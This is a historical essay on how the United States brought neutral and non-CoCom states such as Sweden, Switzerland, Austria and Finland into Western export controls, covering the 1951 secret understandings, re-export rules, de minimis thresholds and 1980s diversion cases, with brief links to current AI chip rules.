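# How the United States brought neutral and non-member states into Western technology controls, from CoCom to AI chips

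## CoCom, re-exports and the countries outside

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was where the United States and its allies agreed which goods to withhold from communist countries. It met in Paris and began work on January 1, 1950, with seven members (the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg). Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia joined later, bringing the membership to the 17 given in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The members kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military uses ("dual-use" goods), and added items only by unanimous consent. CoCom had no treaty. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology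 Assessment, describes its basis as probably a "gentlemen's agreement". Several European governments doubted that the embargo was legal, and publicity might have forced some of them to withdraw. Each government therefore applied the lists through its own export law, and the committee had no power to compel anyone. In the early years, American aid gave members a reason to comply. US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion in 1949, when the region's total trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion.

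The European neutrals (Sweden, Switzerland, Austria, Finland and Ireland) stayed outside CoCom. Its members called any non-communist non-member a "third country", so the term covered Singapore, Malaysia and South Korea as well as the neutrals.

### Two ways around the embargo

Countries outside CoCom could weaken the embargo by passing on Western goods. Re-export means sending goods on from the country that first imported them. Diversion means that goods end up with a user or country for which they were not licensed. In the early 1950s, the Czechoslovak authorities tried hard to import through Switzerland and Sweden what CoCom countries would no longer sell them directly (Jensen-Eriksen 2019, *No room for neutrality?*).

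A country outside CoCom could also sell its own equivalents of controlled goods. Sweden and Switzerland had stayed out of the Second World War, exported industrial goods on a large scale, and could make many of the items on the lists. The United States later called this foreign availability. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, an item had foreign availability when an adversary could get enough of a comparable item from non-CoCom sources to meet its military needs.

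Even small exports from the neutrals could weaken Western controls. If a Swiss firm would fill an order anyway, a British or French government that refused it lost the business and denied Moscow nothing. Jensen-Eriksen finds that European members were therefore unwilling to list items that communist countries could buy elsewhere, and that US officials knew it. The neutrals sometimes ridiculed the idea that their exports could matter to an economy the size of the Soviet Union's, and on volume alone they may have been right.

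The two problems needed different remedies. A US rule attached to US goods could, at least on paper, still apply to an American computer re-exported through Stockholm, but only Swiss export controls could stop the sale abroad of a machine tool designed and made in Switzerland. By the 1980s both problems were occurring together in Asia. Delegations from a panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, visited Japan, South Korea, Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore in early 1986. According to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*, microelectronics and computers at or above CoCom's lowest level of control were on sale over the counter in all five places. Some came from CoCom countries, and others were local copies or no-name products.

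### One shipment, step by step

Suppose that in the mid-1980s a US manufacturer sells a computer to a dealer in a neutral country who plans to resell it to the Soviet bloc.

The manufacturer first looked the machine up on the US control list, which then ran to 128 pages and 240 entries. Less sensitive goods could leave under a general license, a standing permission that needed no application. The firm had to apply to the Commerce Department for a validated license to export a more powerful computer. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* describes the two common kinds. An individual license let the firm send a stated quantity to one recipient over two years. A distribution license let it ship without limit to approved dealers, who could resell within an approved territory without seeking permission for each sale. The neutral country's own laws already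 mattered at this stage. The Department of Commerce's *Briefing Pamphlet on United States Export Controls* (1955) includes, among the questions for a licensing officer, whether the destination country had effective controls over the same commodity.

To support the application, the dealer obtains an import certificate by promising his own government that he will not re-export the computer without its approval. The certificate, which records this promise, goes to the US licensing office. CoCom adopted this procedure early in 1951. Traders forged certificates, so governments began sending each other copies directly, which seems to have largely ended the forgery. US officials could also order an end-use check, an on-the-spot inquiry into whether the buyer could and would use the goods as stated. In 1955 an interagency group under President Eisenhower's Council on Foreign Economic Policy (CFEP)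 reviewed the whole system. The CFEP Drafting Group's *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (1955) calls end-use checks particularly important for buyers in non-member countries with sensitive transshipment areas.

At the American port, a customs officer checks the exporter's declaration against the license and a list of firms that have lost their export privileges. An inspector at the dock checks the packages against the declaration. Customs can seize the computer if the papers do not match. The bill of lading, the carrier's receipt that travels with the cargo, must carry the notice "Diversion contrary to United States law prohibited", so that shippers, forwarders and banks cannot later claim they did not know.

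When the computer arrives, the importing government issues a delivery verification, which certifies that the goods have come under its export control. This second document closes a gap left by the first, since a shipment that disappears on the way gets no verification. But it does not cover what the dealer later does with the computer, and both documents are only as reliable as the government that issues them. Singapore's officials told the 1986 delegation that they had such a system and could track goods through the port. The National Academies panel judged it "largely mythical" because companies rarely if ever applied, the government did not require enforcement, and many US firms there had never heard of the certificates.

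To resell the machine, the dealer needs US Commerce Department permission for any destination that would have required a validated license from the United States. For a sensitive machine bound for the Soviet Union he could expect a refusal, and he sells without applying. If the US government finds out, it can bar him from American goods. By mid-1955 it had opened about 200 such cases since the start of the Cold War, roughly a third of them against foreigners. It used this administrative penalty because it could seldom get enough evidence for a criminal conviction. Unless his own country has a re-export law, the dealer has broken only an American rule. The CFEP Drafting Group noted that in such cases even CoCom governments regarded US action against their firms as unjustified interference.

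The last chance to stop a computer from reaching the Soviet bloc was in transit. From January 1955, CoCom members agreed not to let embargoed goods from another member pass through their territory to the bloc unless a transit authorization certificate showed that the country of origin intended them to go there. This helped in members' ports, such as Rotterdam and Hamburg, but in a neutral port the United States could often only ask the host government to delay the shipment while someone looked for a legal ground to hold it.

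Each of these steps was of some use, but most relied on honest paperwork or on a foreign government's willingness to act. The 1955 review cites an estimate that about 80,000 tons of embargoed forms of copper reached the bloc in 1951. That figure covers shipments from the whole non-communist world, including CoCom members, so countries outside CoCom were not the only source.

### Imports, transshipments and goods in transit

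Customs officers' power to inspect goods depends on how the law classifies them. In 1986 Hong Kong, a British territory that followed CoCom procedures, clearly distinguished three categories. Goods that came ashore and stayed for a time, often while a trader divided them into smaller lots, counted as re-exports when they left and needed a license. Goods moved from one vessel to another for onward carriage were transshipments, which the trader had to register as imports and license as exports. Goods were in transit if they stayed aboard the same ship, or went briefly into a bonded warehouse and back to that ship. The law treated goods in transit as neither imported nor exported, and officials did not examine them.

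A bonded warehouse or zone holds goods under customs supervision before they formally enter the country's trade. Ports compete on how quickly cargo clears these zones, which were also useful to diverters. Austrian officials told the National Academies delegation that they had difficulty with the idea of seizing goods there. They could act on a false label, but without a tip they had no staff to look for "needles in the haystack". Sweden was reluctant too. Neutrality only partly explains this, because CoCom members were not much keener. They would enter a bonded zone if someone brought them evidence, but most had neither the staff nor the interest to go looking, and West German law limited what officials could do with goods in transit.

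The panel concluded that diverters could use Singapore and, to a lesser extent, Hong Kong "with virtual impunity". It inferred this from weak procedures and heavy traffic. The delegations received little specific information about actual cases and admitted that they could not judge the size of the problem. They also found that the other CoCom countries had no re-export controls, a gap that no American rule could close. The same dealer could therefore re-export a West German or Japanese computer more freely than an American one.

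### US law abroad and the $2 chip

Critics called the American re-export rules extraterritorial because they applied US law to transactions outside US territory, often between two foreign firms. The United States claimed jurisdiction if the item came from the United States, if it contained or used US products or technology, or if the exporter was American or American-owned. The second ground was the broadest and could cover a product with no American parts if the maker had worked from US technical data. The National Academies panel noted that this technical data rule mainly affected industrialized countries without comparable controls, and named Switzerland, Sweden, Austria, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore.

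Allies had accepted such claims in the 1950s, when the United States was the only source of many advanced products and was paying for much of Europe's recovery. Even then, some argued that American materials became "nationalized" once a local factory had built them into something else. By the 1980s, Canada, France and Britain had passed laws to protect their sovereignty against US controls. Britain objected on principle, and the Japanese considered the rules a violation of international law. Complaints from outside CoCom were more practical and concerned delays, paperwork and the work of tracing American parts through a product. Swedish companies said they disliked the rules but complied because the American market was too important to abandon. They also said they were designing US components out of their products where they could. If enough firms did so, the controls would end up reducing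 the dependence on American components that made them effective.

The 1986 missions remembered the example of a "$2 U.S. microchip in a $20,000 machine". The chip made up 0.01 percent of the machine's value, but the whole machine needed a US re-export license because, before March 1987, any amount of American content brought a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction.

A de minimis threshold removes such cases by setting a share of US content below which the rules do not apply. The Commerce Department introduced one on March 23, 1987, after proposing 20 percent for most non-communist destinations the year before. The purpose was to ease a major trade dispute with allies, according to *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that now runs these controls. Under the regulation, as CustomsMobile carried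 it in August 2026, the share is the value of the controlled US content divided by the value of the foreign-made item, multiplied by 100. An item at or below the threshold is not subject to the rules on the basis of its US content. Only content that would itself need a license for the item's destination counts, so the same machine can be exempt for one country but not for another. By 2008 there were two thresholds, 10 and 25 percent, depending on the destination. A $20,000 machine with $3,000 of controlled American parts has a US share of 15 percent, so it is exempt under the higher threshold but not the lower. For some goods the threshold is zero. BIS's *De minimis U.S. content*, in the version of January 2025, includes among them certain high-performance foreign-made computers that contain controlled US chips.

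The threshold dealt with the absurd cases but did not settle the dispute over principle. Shortly before European integration in 1992, Europeans were still telling a National Academies delegation that re-export controls threatened national sovereignty. The "nationalized" argument has also survived. Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*, a law firm's account of a recent BIS penalty, describes how trade staff at the US toolmaker Applied Materials reasoned that chipmaking equipment had become foreign through "substantial" transformation in South Korea. On that theory, the company's Korean arm sent, or tried to send, about $126.3 million worth of equipment to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC between November 2020 and July 2022. The AI chip rules that began in 2022, which use country groups and measures of computing power, rest on the same claim that American law still applies to a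 product after it is exported.

The alternative to re-export controls was for the third country to control the goods itself. Most Europeans whom the panel met in 1986 wanted a common approach to third countries and doubted that re-export controls were the solution. Congress had already created an incentive for national controls in Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, which offered CoCom-style licensing to non-member countries with comparable controls.

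### What neutrality required

International law did not prevent neutral states from joining CoCom, although their governments often gave neutrality as the reason they could not. The law of neutrality concerns wars, and the Cold War was not formally a war. Even in wartime, the Hague Convention of 1907 does not oblige a neutral state to stop private firms from selling arms to a belligerent, but any restrictions it imposes must apply equally to both sides. Jensen-Eriksen concludes that international law placed no restrictions on the neutrals' foreign trade. Sweden and Switzerland were legally free to join the embargo, ignore it, or adopt parts of it.

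Joining CoCom was politically difficult for the neutrals because they wanted both blocs to believe that they would stay out of a future war, and open membership of one side's embargo committee would have made that less credible. Trade with the East had limited economic importance for the Swiss, but it was a useful sign of impartiality. Austria told the 1986 delegation that accepting the CoCom lists as a whole was politically impossible, although by then it was enforcing other countries' restrictions on the goods they sent it. The neutrals objected to visible alignment more than to the controls themselves, which left room for secret understandings like those Sweden and Switzerland both reached with Washington in 1951.

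## 1949–1954: secret understandings with the European neutrals

Sweden took part in the Paris talks of January 1949 on joint export controls but declined to join what became CoCom. It told the other governments that it controlled no exports except weapons, according to a chapter by Niklas Stenlås and Mikael Nilsson in Eloranta and Ojala's *East-West Trade and the Cold War* (2005). Switzerland also stayed out, and both governments cited neutrality. In 1949 the Swiss warned the Americans that if their discussions became public, Switzerland would have to flatly deny that it meant to cooperate.

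CoCom's members therefore asked Sweden and Switzerland to take "parallel action" by adopting restrictions close to CoCom's under their own laws and calling them national policy. The restrictions were to cover both re-exports and the neutrals' own products, and both countries found re-exports much easier to give up.

In October 1950 the State Department proposed a way to put pressure on Sweden and Switzerland, in a paper circulated by the secretary of the National Security Council (Lay 1950, *East-West Trade*). CoCom members would stop licensing exports of embargoed goods to the two countries unless their governments promised that neither the goods nor products made from them would reach the Soviet bloc. If the other members refused, the United States would act alone. In the same paper the department argued against coercing allies, because governments would enforce an imposed agreement less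 vigorously than a voluntary one, and because withholding American goods could not by itself stop a country from selling what it made at home. Both objections applied equally to the neutrals, but the department did not raise them in that case.

### Sweden: radar, ball bearings and coal

Dag Hammarskjöld, an economist at the Swedish Foreign Ministry who later led the United Nations, did most of the bargaining for Sweden. He worried that the West would apply the embargo to Sweden as if it were part of the Eastern bloc. In 1949 he suggested that Sweden comply with the embargo without joining it, by widening its existing export controls on "contraband" to include embargoed goods. The government did so late that year. Stenlås and Nilsson write that this pleased the Americans, who told the Swedes that their controls worked better than those of many CoCom members. The US embassy in Stockholm was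 less impressed, and in May 1950 Ambassador Matthews complained of "only vague assurances" about how officials would apply the new decree (*The Ambassador in Sweden (Matthews) to the Secretary of State*, 1950). Sweden was also one of the few Western European countries whose trade with Eastern Europe exceeded its prewar level, and ball bearings accounted for some of the growth.

By then the United States was delaying Swedish orders. Sweden made most of its own weapons but depended on American and British technology, especially radar. In 1948 it had ordered 20 long-range radar stations from the American company Bendix for the coast facing the Soviet Union. They were ready in April 1950, but the State Department held them back. After the Korean War began in June, the department announced that the US Air Force had requisitioned them for NATO allies. Bengt Nilson's *Undéns tredje väg*, which draws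 on Foreign Ministry archives, finds that the Americans did not hide their displeasure with Swedish foreign policy. The US Air Force also had a military objection. Sweden's defense minister had said in 1949 that the country might use the radar against the West in a war, and the Air Force feared for its bombers.

In October 1950 Foreign Minister Östen Undén met Secretary of State Dean Acheson in New York and argued that a well-armed Sweden also served NATO. Acheson agreed, but stressed that sensitive goods must not reach the Soviet bloc. That month, as Jensen-Eriksen recounts, Sweden promised to prevent re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. It also said it sold Swedish war materials only to traditional customers, none of them behind the Iron Curtain. These assurances did not secure the radar stations for Sweden, and in November the State Department confirmed that they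 would go to allies. The Americans still had no promise about civilian goods made in Sweden.

On January 5, 1951, the US ambassador, Walton Butterworth, brought CoCom's new lists to the Swedish Foreign Ministry and urged Sweden to apply them in its trade agreements with the Soviet bloc. The British and French ambassadors followed the next day. CoCom members embargoed everything on List I, held exports of List II goods at existing levels, and only exchanged statistics about List III goods.

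Hammarskjöld dealt with the easier lists first. On January 28 he replied that Sweden followed a principle of "normal trade", under which strategic exports could grow only to traditional customers. No Eastern European country counted as one, so in practice Sweden was applying List II. In March he agreed to share trade statistics, which settled List III. That left List I, which affected very little trade. Swedish officials calculated that it covered 15 million of the 412 million kronor in goods that Sweden sold to the bloc in 1950, and about a quarter of one percent of all Swedish exports. Ball bearings made up 12 million of the 15 million.

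The dispute had therefore narrowed to a single company, SKF of Gothenburg, the only Swedish maker of ball bearings. American soldiers in Korea had found its bearings in a captured Soviet-built tank. SKF answered that they came from a former SKF plant in East Germany, over which it had had no influence since 1939. The Americans then changed their account and described the bearings as a standard model. SKF pointed out that such bearings could equally have come from the United States, which had sold bearings to the Soviet Union before the embargo. It did not press the argument because, after its wartime experience, it wanted above all to avoid publicity and blacklisting.

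SKF estimated that a quarter of its exports went to Eastern Europe and that 90 percent of those were of embargoed types. In the spring of 1951 it promised not to sign new contracts with the bloc for bearings of military importance, though it could go on selling standard bearings there as long as the quantity did not rise. CoCom members had not yet agreed to embargo bearings, and the Swedish Foreign Ministry thought that SKF had gone too far. The Poles concluded that the Swedes had become "more Catholic than the Pope", since Polish buyers whom the Swedes turned away got their bearings from NATO countries instead.

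Butterworth and Hammarskjöld settled the rest in a secret five-point text on June 15, 1951. The Swedish government would do its utmost to avoid licensing exports of embargoed goods in future trade agreements with the bloc. It could still allow such exports when necessary to secure "essential Swedish import interests", as long as it informed the US government first. In return, the American embassy accepted a "moral obligation" to help resolve Sweden's difficulties in Washington.

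Sweden had already received the most valuable part of its reward. In April its ambassador in Washington, Erik Boheman, had written that the United States might release the radar if the two countries reached a real understanding on Eastern trade. In May the State Department licensed all 20 radar stations, and three days later they were aboard a Swedish ship. Acheson attached no conditions to the license, but Nilson has no doubt that Swedish concessions on trade explain the reversal. Other orders moved more slowly, and Swedish diplomats tried all summer without success to get Sweden into the group of countries with priority for military goods.

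The Foreign Ministry told companies to refuse bloc orders for listed goods unless the government approved them, and to blame a lack of capacity or raw materials rather than the embargo. Few companies seem to have objected. Engineering exporters who met a ministry official asked only to see the American lists, because they assumed that Washington, whatever it said in public, would blacklist anyone who ignored the lists.

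Trade talks with Poland, which began in October 1951, soon tested the clause on essential imports. Sweden needed Polish coal because Britain had cut its own coal exports. The Poles asked for much more iron ore and for 15 million kronor worth of ball bearings. When Hammarskjöld told Butterworth that Sweden would have to make some concessions, the ambassador threatened reprisals against SKF's American subsidiaries and suggested that Britain might cut its coal deliveries further. The Swedish cabinet decided to offer no more than 6 million kronor in bearings, the same as in 1950.

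But Sweden had leverage over Britain, which needed Swedish ore for rearmament. The Swedish ambassador in London warned that if Sweden could not sell more bearings to Poland, it might have to send Poland ore that would otherwise go to Britain. Britain refused to back the Americans. Washington then offered to ship a million tons of American coal to Sweden, but the plan failed because Swedish ports could not unload enough ocean-going ships, Sweden lacked the dollars, and Britain would not give up American coal to make it work. On November 9 the State Department conceded that SKF could export as many bearings as Sweden needed to secure its fuel for 1952. Sweden got its coal from Poland for 10 million kronor worth of bearings, only 3 million of it in embargoed types. Because prices had risen, Poland received no more bearings than the year before.

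Swedes have argued since 1990 about what kind of commitment the understanding was. Stenlås and Nilsson call it a treaty that the two men signed. Sverker Åström, a diplomat who helped shape Swedish policy at the time, and Yngve Möller, Undén's biographer, maintained that it was not a formal agreement between states. Möller also thought all five points were compatible with neutrality. Paul Cole, an American researcher, held that it aligned Sweden's trade policy with that of NATO countries. The Polish case does not quite fit Cole's reading, because Sweden kept a right to put its own imports first and Washington eventually honored it. Still, the Swedish government seems to have found the text embarrassing, since neither Undén nor Hammarskjöld disclosed its existence to the Advisory Council on Foreign Affairs, the body through which the government consulted the other political parties.

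### Switzerland: from "normal" to "essential" trade

Eastern Europe's share of Swiss trade was already falling, from 8.5 percent in 1947 to 5.7 percent in 1950. The trade signaled impartiality, but it also brought in compensation for Swiss property that communist governments had nationalized. Those governments paid through deductions from what Swiss importers owed them. Poland, for example, had agreed in 1949 to pay 53.5 million francs, partly through deductions of 6 to 18 percent on coal. If the Swiss bought less from Poland, the former owners had to wait longer for their money. In July 1951, Heinrich Homberger of the Swiss Federation of Commerce and Industry, which helped make trade policy, warned colleagues that the payments would end if the trade stopped.

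The Swiss started with their own measures, as Klaus Ammann describes in another chapter of the Eloranta and Ojala volume. In December 1950 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, decided to monitor trade in certain products, and in January 1951 it introduced optional import certificates. Homberger then proposed that exports to the bloc should not exceed "normal trade", the average of recent years, so nobody could accuse the Swiss of filling orders that CoCom members had turned down. This satisfied Britain and France.

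In April 1951 the United States blocked 40 Swiss requests for American goods. *Trade Between the Soviet Bloc and Sweden and Switzerland*, by the US interagency Special Committee on East–West Trade, described the policy that spring. Washington would license no goods on the strictest lists for Switzerland, except for certain pending orders where it had definite information that the Swiss were not exporting the same type of goods. On June 11 the Federal Council discussed a decree to monitor exports. Dodis, the database of Swiss diplomatic documents, files the minutes of that meeting under the agreement that followed. The Swiss also invited an American delegation to Bern, partly to avoid appearing to act only under pressure.

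Harold Linder, a deputy assistant secretary of state, led the Americans, and Jean Hotz, head of the Swiss government's Division of Commerce, led the Swiss. Linder's reports went to Washington under the name of the US minister in Bern. The first, *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State* (Patterson, 1951), explained why the Americans objected to "normal" trade. The Swiss proposed annual quotas worth $5 million for new orders, based on their exports in 1949–50. They also wanted to complete existing contracts, which would add about $6 million in 1951 alone. Total exports that year might thus reach nearly twice the "normal" level, which was itself well above the $3 million average of 1947–48. The quotas also included $1 million of goods that Switzerland did not produce, such as nickel and diamonds, which the Swiss wanted the right to re-export.

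The figures were also incomplete, because the Swiss had asked some 900 firms about a list of 102 items that left out CoCom's original embargo list. The Swiss suggested that trade in the omitted items was probably insignificant. Linder answered that he could not buy a horse after examining only its north end. He wanted embargoed goods banned outright, with no quotas, but the Swiss called an embargo "impossible". When Homberger asked what would become of Switzerland's pending license applications, Linder said he could not recommend approving them. The meeting broke up, but the Swiss asked for another later that day. Patterson reported on July 4 that the American delegation was convinced its firmness had shaken them.

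The United States and Switzerland reached an oral "gentlemen's agreement" on July 23, 1951, known as the Hotz–Linder agreement. The Swiss cut exports of List I goods from a "normal" to an "essential" level. Linder, who had demanded a complete ban, accepted a ban in principle that allowed exports in justified cases. The Swiss limits remained somewhat looser than CoCom's.

Ammann doubts that Switzerland gave up much with the concession. In the following year Swiss exporters used 4.2 million francs of an allowance of 8.4 million for List I goods, and only 9.7 million of 65 million for List II. Swiss officials told the Americans no more than they had to about how the controls worked, despite repeated inquiries from the US legation. In September 1954, after CoCom had relaxed its own embargo, the Federal Council ended the agreement, but it continued to restrict trade, and the Soviets considered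 the restrictions too strict.

### Austria, Finland and Ireland

Austria and Finland had less room to bargain than the other neutrals. Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955, and Finland bordered the Soviet Union and sent it war reparations in goods until 1952. CoCom members therefore controlled exports to both countries. They sold Austria and Finland what the two countries needed for normal peacetime use, mostly refused them munitions, and regularly reported strategic exports there to CoCom's secretariat. Members did not want to be much stricter, because shortages could have helped local communists and pushed both countries toward the Soviet bloc.

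Austria and Finland also quietly cooperated with the embargo. In 1948 US and Austrian authorities set up a system to keep strategic goods from going to the Eastern bloc. American Screening Committees in Vienna and Helsinki monitored US shipments to Austria and Finland, and local officials helped US and British staff unofficially and in secret. Austria's help depended on its government's ability to monitor trade closely, which it lost after liberalizing trade in December 1955.

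Finland did not make even an oral agreement, but Jensen-Eriksen shows from confidential government papers that American diplomats formed close relations with key Finnish officials and industrialists and gradually came to trust them. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, who published the first comprehensive book on CoCom in 1968, had no access to those papers and considered Finnish cooperation unthinkable. The Americans told CoCom that they had found "no evidence of diversions" of US goods sold to Finland. The diplomats who relied on these contacts were also judging the results, so their verdict deserves some caution. Still, Finnish firms had a financial reason to keep Western parts out of their exports to the Soviet Union, because they paid for the parts in hard currency and the Soviets paid them in rubles that Finland could not convert.

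The Finns refused to stop selling their own strategic products, such as tankers and copper. The communist countries bought between a fifth and a quarter of Finland's exports, on terms unusually profitable for Finnish companies. The Americans complained but never got their way. The conflict faded because CoCom shortened its lists in 1954 and 1958, dropping many of the goods Finland was selling.

Ireland traded very little with the bloc, so it lost very little by limiting that trade. Till Geiger, the historian who has studied the Irish case most closely, suggests that the limits gave Irish politicians an easy way to show that they were anti-communist.

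### Why the neutrals complied, and what the Battle Act added

The obvious explanation for the neutrals' concessions is that the United States could harm their economies. Sweden and Switzerland both made their main concessions after the United States had withheld goods they needed, and business leaders in both countries feared a return of the Second World War blacklists. From 1948, a clause in the Marshall Plan legislation also let Washington refuse aid that would help recipients supply strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

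The best-known of these laws, the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, or Battle Act, threatened an immediate end to American aid for any country that exported List I goods to the bloc. It cannot explain the Swedish and Swiss understandings, because Congress approved it on October 26, 1951, several months after they were reached. Neither country had much aid to lose, either. The Special Committee on East–West Trade noted that Sweden had received loans and conditional aid but no direct grants and was not planning to ask for more, and that Switzerland received no Marshall aid. The committee recommended against ending assistance to either country. Export licenses gave Washington more leverage, since both countries bought American goods that they could not easily get elsewhere.

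The Battle Act began to affect Sweden through arms purchases. In February 1952 President Truman declared Sweden eligible to buy military equipment from the US government, and an exchange of notes that summer set the terms. Sweden agreed not to re-export American equipment without permission and, according to Stenlås and Nilsson, came under the act's rules on war materials. Swedish cooperation, which had been informal, was now partly a condition of buying American arms. American leverage was still limited because Britain remained Sweden's main foreign supplier of military technology until at least the end of the 1950s and at some point sold to Sweden against American wishes.

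Conviction, as well as fear of retaliation, seems to have led the neutrals to cooperate. A British official who followed the Swiss talks suspected that the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians". Most Finnish industrialists were strongly anti-communist, including many who traded heavily with the Soviet Union, and working with American officials let them show that they belonged to the West when their country could not join its alliance. Stenlås and Nilsson suggest that the United States used the embargo to find out where hesitant countries stood. Conviction probably made the controls easier to run once they existed, but fear of retaliation better explains their timing, because the decisive steps in Sweden and Switzerland closely followed delays in licensing.

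### What the neutrals gave up and what they kept

Jensen-Eriksen concludes that none of these countries could resist American demands and that they failed the embargo's test of their neutrality. His trade figures, however, suggest that their business interests fared better. During the Korean War the neutrals supplied roughly half of non-communist countries' exports to socialist Europe, and at the end of the 1950s their share was still close to 40 percent. This was, he argues, because their restrictions were looser than those of CoCom members and because communist governments seem to have regarded small neutral countries as less dangerous trading partners.

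The neutrals' high share in large part reflects an overall fall in East–West trade, during which they held on to business better than CoCom members did. The figures also cover all goods, strategic or not, and combine countries in very different positions. Finland and Austria had strong reasons to trade with the East, while Switzerland had little interest in it and Ireland even less.

Some industries did lose business. SKF gave up a valuable line of trade, and Swiss machine exports to the bloc suffered. Jensen-Eriksen treats these exports as the one part of Swiss trade that the Hotz–Linder agreement clearly affected. Ammann instead blames the difficulty of dealing with planned economies and the better terms that Swiss manufacturers could find elsewhere. The unused quotas partly support him, since a quota is unlikely to hold back firms that leave half of it unfilled. But the quotas covered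 whole lists of goods, so a machine builder could lose an order while there was plenty of room under other headings.

On balance, the claim that the neutrals could not resist holds for re-exports and, with exceptions, for the few embargoed goods Sweden and Switzerland made themselves. The neutrals lost little by giving these up, and Washington cared about them most. When a neutral needed a sale to pay for something essential, it held out with some success. Sweden got its coal, and Finland went on selling ships and copper. The United States had wanted a complete embargo from the Swiss but accepted less. The neutrals gave way on most of what the Americans asked for, but most of their Eastern trade lay outside these concessions.

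### Form, content and the cost of negotiating alone

Birgit Karlsson, a historian of Swedish trade policy, explains that both governments could be satisfied because for the United States "the contents of policy were more important than the form", while for Sweden the form mattered more. Hammarskjöld's ministry told Western governments that Sweden's actual conduct was what counted, and argued to Eastern governments that without formal discrimination there was no discrimination at all. Only the terms of the arrangement had to stay secret. In March 1951 a British minister told the House of Commons that talks with Sweden and Switzerland on export controls were continuing (Hansard, 1951).

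By staying outside CoCom, a neutral gave up any say in the lists and had to keep proving that it could be trusted. Members voted on the lists, and the small ones could join together to block an American proposal. Karlsson compares Sweden with Denmark, which belonged to CoCom and often defended its own interests there. In her view, Denmark kept a relatively independent trade policy even as a formal member, while Sweden made extensive concessions despite its formal independence.

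The neutrals never formed a bloc, though they might have bargained better together. The Swiss and the Swedes consulted each other, and Dodis lists a Swiss conversation in Stockholm with Hammarskjöld, Undén and the prime minister, Tage Erlander, that covered East–West trade. Norway and Denmark passed the Swedes information about CoCom's internal discussions, and in 1951 the Danes resisted attempts to pressure Sweden and Switzerland. But while Sweden was defending its own right to an independent trade policy, it was sending CoCom reports on the strategic goods it exported to Finland.

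## 1955–1987: diversion cases and new export rules in the European neutrals

After the mid-1950s the neutrals had less to withhold from the Soviet bloc because CoCom was controlling fewer items. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* counts 285 items on the embargo list in January 1952, 170 in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958. The list later grew again and settled at about 150 items. Members also made more use of exceptions, which were one-time permissions to sell a listed item to a communist country. CoCom approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977. By 1978 about half of the exceptions were American, perhaps because so many concerned computers, in which US firms led the world. The American use of exceptions probably made it harder to ask Swedish or Swiss firms for restraint.

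Ships and copper came off the lists, but electronics stayed on. Jensen-Eriksen, citing US memoranda to CoCom from 1960 and 1961, reports that American officials were soon complaining about Sweden again, objecting that goods sent there were being redirected to the Eastern bloc. They approached many Swedish companies to stop them from selling embargoed US electronics to the bloc.

The secret understandings of 1951 were by then a weak basis for such complaints. The Swiss had ended theirs in 1954, and the Swedish text had always allowed exceptions. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment described both countries' cooperation with CoCom as informal and "somewhat unpredictable". The Office thought neither country wanted a sale to cause a serious confrontation, but neither was much interested in a formal arrangement. Their cooperation mattered because both were major alternative sources of some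 listed products. When US specialists reviewed the CoCom list, they compared what American, allied, neutral and communist manufacturers could make.

### What changed around 1980

In *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War*, Jensen-Eriksen (2019) traces the harder American line of the 1980s to a 1976 Defense Department task force. Its chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, wanted the government to focus less on individual products and more on design and manufacturing know-how. The task force recommended that the United States sell the neutrals only technology it would also sell to the Soviet Union. During détente, few people in the Carter administration or Congress wanted to accept the commercial and diplomatic consequences of such a policy.

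Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and President Carter responded with sanctions that covered some high technology. License applications from Finnish companies began to stall in Washington. The Reagan administration went further after taking office in January 1981. That October, the US Customs Service launched Operation Exodus against the smuggling of high technology, and by 1983 it had 300 agents working on it full-time.

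The French "Farewell" papers gave European governments their own reason to take diversion seriously. In 1981 French intelligence obtained the 1979 and 1980 editions of what was in effect a Soviet shopping list for Western technology. When a National Academies delegation visited Paris in 1986, it found that the papers had changed French policy "rather dramatically". The government had permanently assigned its General Secretariat for National Defense to investigate evasion, and French companies were, if anything, too careful about exports to the Warsaw Pact. The delegation also noted French concern about technology available from non-member countries, including European ones.

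A Military-Industrial Commission in Moscow drew up requests for Western technology, and a special directorate of the KGB, the Soviet security service, had officers abroad to meet them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, US intelligence identified more than 30,000 pieces of Western equipment and over 400,000 technical documents that the Soviets had acquired in the five years to 1982. Most of the material was American in origin, and most of it came through Western Europe and Japan. These figures do not separate the neutrals from CoCom members, but judging by KGB staffing, the neutrals were not its main target. In 1975 it had 22 officers working on technology in Paris and nine in London, compared with six in Helsinki.

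American officials nevertheless had reason to concentrate on the neutrals, because they expected Soviet buyers to turn to countries outside CoCom as its members tightened their controls. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who designed much of the new policy, also revived the old argument that allies would not accept stricter rules if the communist countries could switch suppliers. In January 1985 President Reagan ordered the Defense Department to review sales of commercial technology to a group of "gray area" countries that included Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland.

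### Datasaab and the Soviet air traffic control system

By then two cases had drawn more attention to Sweden than to any other neutral. The first began as a civilian export. In September 1975 Stansaab, an electronics company owned equally by the Swedish state and the manufacturer Saab-Scania, signed a contract worth about 320 million kronor for air traffic control centers in Moscow, Kiev and Mineralnye Vody. The Soviets wanted the system for the 1980 Moscow Olympics.

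The project was public, and FV-Nytt (1980), the magazine of the Swedish Air Force, described the Mineralnye Vody center after it opened in 1979. The center had two Swedish Censor 932 computers, one in reserve, and 16 workstations that showed each aircraft's position, identity, speed and height. The Soviet aviation authorities had never before used a foreign supplier for equipment of this kind.

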